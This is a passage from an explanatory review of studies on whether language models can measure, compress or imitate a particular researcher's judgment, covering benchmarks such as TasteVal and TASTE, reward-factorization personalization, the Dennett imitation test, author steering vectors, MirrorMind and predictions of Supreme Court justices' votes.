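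Such a profile is a sensible start for somebody trying to copy that researcher. A few trait directions might hold roughly the same information, namely how harsh she is and what she tends to like. But the profile helps little with a technique she hasn't rated before, and it doesn't explain why she dislikes synthetic data. If she dislikes it because she has seen it give misleading results, she might welcome a synthetic-data project that avoids the problem, but the profile would predict another low score.

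### Taste measured by results

TASTE measures research taste only against other researchers' opinions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures it by results, testing how well a model designs experiments when someone else has already chosen the problem. The model describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. The coding agent is always the same, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison much.

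Jaffe and Sherburn used eight open-ended tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computation on one graphics processor. They recruited 24 human experts, with at least two attempting each task under the same limits, and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient, which they define as having twice the experimental taste.

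Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The 24 experts were spread over eight tasks, so the best human attempt at a task was usually the best of about three. The model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did.

Experimental design therefore has a common standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a model can meet it better than experts without copying any of them. Part of this skill looks like compressed knowledge. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, so Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main test. Newer models predicted better, closing about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

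The experts still had some better habits. In their strongest attempts, they first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. The tasks also provided a clear score to improve, which many research problems lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. With only four tasks, this drop could be due to chance.

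Opus 5 therefore roughly matched the experts on those four tasks when it could see its scores, but was close to chance at predicting the preferences in TASTE. *TastyBench*, a 2025 benchmark, separates strategic taste, which includes choosing a good problem, from tactical taste, which includes designing experiments and interpreting their results. This distinction helps explain the difference in performance, because TasteVal covers only tactical taste, while judging the proposals in TASTE also requires a view about whether the problem matters.

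Finding an objective standard for strategic taste is harder. TastyBench used how quickly papers gathered citations as its standard, and had models rank 38 papers on training language models to reason. The models of late 2025 did poorly, but nobody had tested whether people would do better. Citations also partly reflect an author's prestige and access to computing power.

Another possible standard is what institutions accept. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, trained language models on journals' publication decisions and tested them on research pitches in management. Eleven frontier models without this training barely beat chance, while the trained models showed judgment that both the frontier models and human experts lacked. This is evidence that a model can learn a field's shared standard from enough decisions. But those decisions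 come from many editors and reviewers, so their individual differences largely average out.

### Good taste and a particular person's taste

Improving a model's taste and making it resemble one researcher's are different aims, and beyond a certain point they conflict. Suppose one project in each pair is better, and the researcher picks it 80 per cent of the time. A model that always picked the better project would disagree with the researcher 20 per cent of the time.

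| Model | How often it is right (%) | How often it agrees with her (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As good as she is, with unrelated mistakes | 80 | 68 |
| Always right | 100 | 80 |
| Perfect copy of her | 80 | 100 |

Moving from the first row to the second makes the model agree with her more often, so better general judgment can look like better imitation. But general judgment alone can't raise agreement above 80 per cent; beyond that, the model has to make the same mistakes she does. TasteVal's measure doesn't reward matching her mistakes, because it rates two researchers as equally good if they reach the same score in the same time, even if they run entirely different experiments.

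A safety group would usually prefer a model that is always right, but it couldn't recognise one without an agreed score. So if researchers share a common standard of taste, a copy of a trusted researcher is a second-best substitute for good taste. No model can always be right if taste is individual preference, and the choice of whom to copy then decides which projects get done.

### Taste as a few weights

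The best case for storing taste in a few numbers comes from work on personalised chatbots. Companies usually train a chatbot with a reward model, which scores replies according to what people tend to prefer. A single reward model averages over everybody. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instead gave each person a set of weights on scores that all users share. A reply's reward is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the person's weight, which is the same form as the trait-by-question model. The difference D between the rewards of two replies then gives the probability that the person prefers the first:

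probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

The same approach could describe research taste, and two weights per person are enough to produce disagreement. Suppose project A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for tractability, and project B scores 1 and 2. A researcher with weights of 1 on novelty and 0.5 on tractability gives A a reward of 3.5 and B a reward of 2. D is 1.5, so she prefers A with a probability of 82 per cent. A colleague with weights of 0.25 and 1.5 gives A 2.25 and B 3.25, and prefers A with a probability of 27 per cent.

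Shenfeld and colleagues found that using more than six shared scores brought little further improvement when they had 40 answers from each user. This may be partly because 40 answers are too few to estimate more weights well. The real users in their dataset had also judged different replies from one another, so a language model supplied additional judgments on behalf of simulated people. In a small test with 28 volunteers, the system learned from 15 choices by each person, and the volunteers then preferred its replies to GPT-4o's standard ones 67 per cent of the time.

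*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on more real people. The table shows how often the method predicted which of two texts a person preferred.

| Texts and people | One reward model for everyone (%) | Individual weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies, 1,286 people | 62.5 | 71.0 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 40 people | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Chatbot replies, 2,000 simulated people with very diverse tastes | 86.4 | 93.8 |

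The gain in the first row is impressive because the method had, on average, fewer than four example conversations per person. It shows that a short list of weights can capture some lasting differences between people's preferences. The gain for summaries is much smaller, perhaps because the 40 people were paid annotators working on a fairly narrow task. We can learn little from the simulated people about how many numbers it takes to describe a real person, because Bose and colleagues built each simulated person as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so ten numbers were bound to be enough.

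These are mostly preferences about manner. When Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the main dimensions in their simulated data, the labels included informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate, which matched some of the preferences they had built into the simulated users. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), which presents a more recent method of this kind, illustrates the problem by contrasting a user who prefers formal replies with one who prefers casual ones.

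A shared score with individual weights describes judgements of formality well, because people mostly agree on how formal a reply is and differ in whether they like it. The method is harder to extend to research, because researchers often disagree about the scores themselves. If one thinks a technique will generalise and another doesn't, they will score the same proposal differently for importance even if they give importance the same weight. Changing the weights can represent the 21 per cent of disagreements in TASTE that concerned values, but it poorly represents the 32 per cent that concerned knowledge and beliefs. Fan and colleagues' system for scientific taste has the same limit, because it gives every researcher the same scores for a proposal.

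Baig and colleagues' data also show how much depends on who supplies the scores. They had models compare the proposals in each pair for importance, tractability and novelty, then correlated these comparisons with the models' own preferences and with the researchers' labels. These are the correlations for Fable 5:

| Criterion, as judged by Fable 5 | Correlation with its own preferences | Correlation with the researchers' labels |
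|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.34 | −0.36 |
| Novelty | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Part of the gap between the model and the researchers seems to come from how much weight they give to novelty and importance. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that Fable 5 considered more novel, while Fable 5's own preferences mostly followed importance. A direction could plausibly make the model give novelty more weight, which might bring its preferences closer to theirs. But even the strongest of the three correlations with the researchers' labels was only 0.36, which corresponds to about 13 per cent of the variance. The low figure for importance may mean that the researchers cared little about it, or that they had a different idea of which projects were important. In the second case, giving importance more weight wouldn't bring the model's idea of it closer to theirs.

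Nobody seems to have measured how many weights it would take to describe a researcher's taste. The scores from TASTE can't show this, because the differences among ten people span at most nine dimensions, however complicated their tastes are. Measuring it would require many more researchers to judge the same proposals twice, some weeks apart, without discussing them.

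## Attempts to imitate particular thinkers

Several groups have made language models imitate real people and then tested the imitations. A good score can mean that the model writes like the person (manner), writes about the same subjects (topic), or reaches the same conclusions (judgment). The proposals to copy named researchers require a model to match the researcher's judgment.

The researcher who criticised the plan for a lie detector worried that the detector was only picking up the topic of conversation, and said it wasn't worth three months. Suppose three copies of her read the same plan.

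| What the copy writes | Sounds like her | Raises her concern | Reaches her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check it isn't just reading the topic. Then build it." | Yes | Yes | No |
| A friendly page about staffing that advises against the project | No | No | Yes |
| A friendly page about topic controls that approves the project | No | Yes | No |

Her colleagues would probably mistake the first copy for her, but a group that wanted her judgment would do better with the second. We can check what a test measures by asking how well a model would score if it had learned only her style, or only her subjects.

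### Passing as Daniel Dennett

An early attempt imitated Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. Dennett wrote short answers to ten philosophical questions, and the model answered each one four times. The researchers discarded answers that were too short, and two for other reasons, but never selected answers for quality.

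Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to pick out his answer from the five and succeeded 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 per cent, and the researchers had expected at least 80. Readers of a philosophy blog managed 48 per cent. Members of the public, who only had to identify which answer a human philosopher had written, did little better than chance.

The experts' 51 per cent success rate overstates how well the model imitated Dennett, because each question had four machine answers and only one of his. The experts' wrong choices were spread over those four, so they chose a typical machine answer about 12 per cent of the time, a quarter as often as Dennett's. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much each answer resembled something he might say, and gave his own answers an average of 3.7 and the model's 2.3.

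On two questions, though, more experts chose a machine answer than Dennett's own. One of them asked whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents that can act on them. Only five experts chose this answer. Eleven chose the most popular machine answer, which contradicted Dennett by saying that some robots already have beliefs and desires.

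That answer was plausible because some of Dennett's early work can be read as generous about attributing beliefs to machines. He later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he does regard chess computers as very limited agents whose moves we can predict by attributing beliefs to them. The experts judged each answer against what they knew of Dennett's writing, and the model had learned from the same writing. A model can therefore pass this test by giving the answer that readers would expect from Dennett, even when he would answer differently.

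Experts could also recognise Dennett for reasons unrelated to his thinking. They scored highest on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, at 80 and 76 per cent correct. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model nearly always used their surnames. A model that shared all his opinions of the two men could still have failed to pass as Dennett because it was too formal.

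Some of the model's answers were far from Dennett's views. One was that chimpanzees are very unlikely to be able to suffer, which the experts rated 1.2 out of 5. Schwitzgebel and colleagues concluded that the model did not reliably represent what Dennett thought, even where it captured his style. GPT-3 is very old for a language model, and a current one would presumably fool more experts. But the test would still measure whether experts recognise Dennett, so we still wouldn't know how often he agreed with the model.

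### One direction for each author

Later work has tried to capture individual authors with steering instead of fine-tuning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, computed one direction per person. For each text the person had written, a general-purpose model wrote a generic text from the same prompt. The direction is the average difference between the activations for the real and generic texts. Subtracting the generic activations is meant to remove the subject matter and leave only the style.

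Adding each person's direction to Llama 2 7B made the wording of its scholarly paper titles overlap more with the titles the person had really written, raising the score from 0.109 to 0.137. For abstracts, the score hardly moved, from 0.2056 to 0.2060. Titles may leave more room for personal habits, such as length or a fondness for puns, whereas most of an abstract reports what a study did and found.

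Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, argue that such directions still contain a lot of subject matter, which can make a model imitate the topics of a person's past texts. They tested this by changing the topics and lengths of the texts used to compute the directions. Performance fell less with their own method, which first converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, whose entries tend to correspond to recognisable features. The method also adds a separate direction for each kind of situation a person writes in. Llama 3 8B's overlap score for scholarly titles was 0.430 with this method and 0.388 without any personalisation.

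Separating a researcher's style from her subject matter is useful for ghostwriting, but it could make a copy of her judgment worse, because her judgment includes her opinions about particular methods and problems. The better a method isolates style, the more certain we can be that the direction contains only style.

Neither study tested the steered model on making decisions. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the texts on five criteria, including consistency of style and fit with the person's preferences. But GPT-5 can only judge whether a text seems right for that person, much as the experts did with Dennett.

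### Predicting a scientist's next paper

The test of *MirrorMind*, the system that stores a scientist's papers, changing interests and concepts separately, is less about manner. Its benchmark, Sci-Twin, covers 200 scientists chosen at random from many fields, with 30 to 60 papers each. Half of the questions are about whether a scientist has worked on a particular concept. In the other half, labelled "style-based", the model is given a scientist's recent papers and has to pick the next one from ten candidates.

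A language model had rewritten the candidate papers' titles and abstracts as summaries, so these questions have little to do with writing style, despite their label. The table shows how often each system picked the right paper. The three systems listed between "no memory" and MirrorMind are general-purpose memory systems, not designed to imitate scientists.

| System | With Qwen3-14B (%) | With GPT-4o-mini (%) |
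|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| No memory | 37.4 | 42.1 |
| mem0 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| HippoRAG2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| MemoryOS | 46.8 | 46.1 |
| MirrorMind | 49.3 | 52.4 |

The improvement from 37.4 to 49.3 per cent on about 1,600 questions is too large to be due to chance. The developers see it as a step towards reproducing "how a scientist thinks and reasons, rather than merely what they know".

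A simpler explanation is that scientists tend to stay with their subjects. If someone's last five papers were about coral reefs and only one of the ten candidates mentions coral, we can find her next paper without knowing anything about how she reasons. This would explain why the models, even with no memory, did almost four times as well as guessing, since the question itself presumably included what each scientist had been working on.

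It would also explain much of the improvement from adding a memory, because more of her papers give a fuller picture of her subjects. With Qwen, MemoryOS achieved 79 per cent of MirrorMind's gain over having no memory. With GPT-4o-mini, HippoRAG2 was the best of the general-purpose systems and achieved 53 per cent. MirrorMind's remaining advantage might come from its description of how the scientist reasons or from a better record of her topics. The comparison can't separate the two because it tests the whole system at once.

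An accuracy of about 50 per cent doesn't require any model of the scientist's reasoning. A program that always used topic to rule out eight of the ten candidates, and then guessed between the other two, would be right half the time, which is slightly better than MirrorMind with Qwen. MirrorMind can't be working in exactly this way, because the right paper would then always be among its top three choices, and it was there only 73 per cent of the time.

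A scientist may have good reasons for staying with a subject, but a model can predict that she will stay without capturing those reasons. Such a model would be of little help when she is deciding whether to leave. Her next paper also depends on grants, students and co-authors, so even a perfect copy of her judgment might not predict it.

Two changes would make the test more informative. All ten candidates could be about the same narrow subject, so that the model would have to choose between, say, a field survey of bleached coral and a laboratory experiment on it. The developers could also add to their comparison a program that simply picks the candidate most similar to the scientist's latest papers.

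### A hundred digital twins and one direction

In survey research, a digital twin is a model that is given a real person's survey record and answers as that person. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) steered twins of 100 people from the Twin-2K-500 survey, using Llama 3.1 8B for all of them. Each person's description was about 2,000 words long and included demographics, psychological test scores and a few of the person's own answers.

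The study imitates a standard psychology experiment in which people write about a time when they felt grateful, or about their morning routine, and then rate their feelings. In one version the twins did the writing, and in the other Fan instead added a gratitude direction computed from about 500 texts by real participants. A parallel experiment used memories of having no control over a situation.

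After writing about gratitude, the twins rated the feeling 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 after writing about their routine. Steering had the same effect at a strength of about 2.7. At 3.9, the highest strength tested, the average rose to 6.2, but more than a quarter of the twins' answers were unusable. In the experiment about control, even the weakest steering had a larger effect than writing.

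Fan added the same direction to all 100 twins, so the differences between them came from their written descriptions. The study therefore tests whether a direction can reproduce the average effect of an experience, not whether it can capture how an individual thinks. Fan also compared the twins with published group averages rather than with the answers of the individuals they were meant to imitate.

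Twins that gave higher ratings after writing also tended to give higher ratings under weak steering, with correlations of 0.32 for gratitude and 0.63 for control. Fan explicitly declines to treat this agreement as evidence that the twins match individual people, because there was no human benchmark for it. This caution is justified because each twin had the same description in both versions, so the model could misrepresent a person in the same way both times. If it always portrays a certain retired teacher as ungrateful, the twin's two scores will agree even if the real teacher is very grateful.

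The direction may reflect topic as well as feeling. A simple classifier given only the participants' words could tell the gratitude texts from the morning-routine texts without error. Fan thinks the results are compatible with a direction that tracks topic and wording at least as much as emotion.

### Simulated researchers who represent nobody

In *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent works on 200 scientific tasks with a simulated researcher, who reviews its plans or supplies missing information. Each simulated researcher's profile typically has about 200 attributes, far more than a handful of traits. One is an engineer who likes detailed, concrete explanations, and another has a business background and prefers brief, direct messages.

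In the detailed tests, which used GPT-6 Astra for both roles, the profiles most clearly affected how much the two models wrote. When the researcher was an agronomist who favoured detailed guidance, the agent wrote about 1,100 more tokens per task than when the researcher had no profile. The profiles made no statistically significant difference to how often the agent used its tools or how much of the missing information it obtained.

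Even 200 attributes mostly changed manner, but little else could change in this benchmark. Wu and colleagues wanted to test how agents cope with different collaborators, so they kept the scientific facts and the grading the same for every profile.

For that purpose, the collaborators only have to be varied. Wu and colleagues write that a simulated profile is not evidence of a faithful representation of a real researcher, and they don't claim to reconstruct anyone's beliefs or behaviour. Their results therefore can't show how well a real researcher's profile would predict her decisions.

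### Fourteen numbers for a judge

The closest test of judgment comes from law. Lawyers often read a judge's past opinions to anticipate how the judge will decide their case. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, turned this into an experiment on US Supreme Court justices. They scored each justice on fourteen scales, each running between two opposing views of law. One scale runs from natural law, which ties a law's validity to morality, to legal positivism, which ties it to how the law was made.

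A language model rated a justice's past opinions on every scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings to get the fourteen numbers. The model then received these numbers, the facts of a new case and a yes-or-no legal question, but not the justice's name, and had to predict the justice's answer.

Each of the 110 test cases had one majority opinion and one dissent, whose authors gave opposite answers to the question. Without a profile, the model has the same information about both authors, so whatever it answers is right for one and wrong for the other, and its accuracy is exactly 50 per cent. This pairing serves the same purpose as the item-mean baseline, since a model can't score better by knowing how such cases usually end.

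| Average of ten models | Majority author (%) | Dissenting author (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.0 |
| With the fourteen numbers | 82.9 | 40.6 | 61.7 |

To be right about both authors in a case, a model has to change its answer when the profile changes. The figures in the table imply that models were right about both in at least 23.5 per cent of cases (82.9 + 40.6 − 100) and at most 40.6 per cent, the accuracy for dissenters. For the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the limits are 42 and 53 per cent. Its overall accuracy was 71.2 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for the weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

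This is the best evidence so far that a short list of numbers can predict a real person's judgments on new questions. None of the fourteen numbers describes the case, so the result also fits the idea that a few coordinates can select a position and the model can infer its details.

But justices are probably easier to summarise than researchers. Everyone on the court reads the same briefs and record, so differences in knowledge, which divided Mira and Tess, matter much less. Justices may also resemble the state legislators, whose opinions a single ideological scale described well. A single number from liberal to conservative might do nearly as well as the fourteen, and comparing the fourteen with no profile can't rule this out.

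Zheng and colleagues also put the numbers in the prompt, where the model can reason about them. If it reads that a justice gives more weight to the text of a law than to its purpose, it can look for a conflict between the two in the case. Adding a vector to its activations might not lead it to do this.

*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) prompts a model to produce a named justice's next remark to an advocate, in keeping with the justice's politics and way of reading statutes. Responding to these remarks is useful practice for the advocate, but a question can be convincing without indicating how the justice will vote.

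### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have steered a model towards a named researcher or author and then scored it on judgments the person made separately. Bas and Novak came closest when they steered a model towards Marie Curie and three other famous scientists, but they measured only how much the answers resembled those people. Zheng and colleagues used real people's decisions but did not steer a model. Du and colleagues steered towards individual users but scored the resulting text and web actions.

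An experiment could fill this gap by asking 20 researchers to choose one proposal from each of 200 pairs, all written after the model's training ended. The researchers would make each choice twice, some weeks apart, without discussing their choices. The experimenters would use half of the pairs to find the multipliers on a shared set of trait directions that best reproduced each researcher's choices, then test those multipliers on the other half. That would give 2,000 test choices, compared with 92 pairs in the TASTE benchmark.

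The steered model's accuracy would mean little without several comparisons.

| What the steered model has to beat | What it would mean if it did |
|---|---|
| The choice most of the other researchers made | It has captured something specific to her |
| The same model with a colleague's multipliers | Her multipliers do more than improve its judgment in general |
| The same model with her trait scores written in the prompt | Steering adds something to a description of her |
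| The same model with her papers and notes in the prompt | A few numbers can do better than her written record |

Her own choices from the first round would show how well anyone could hope to predict the second.

How the experimenters found the multipliers would also matter. A safety group would prefer to estimate them from her published writing, because then she wouldn't have to judge anything. But that method might fail simply because her papers are a poor guide to where she stands. Fitting the multipliers directly to her choices gives the compression claim its best chance. If even those multipliers predicted her other choices no better than a colleague's multipliers did, that set of directions would not capture what is distinctive about her judgment.
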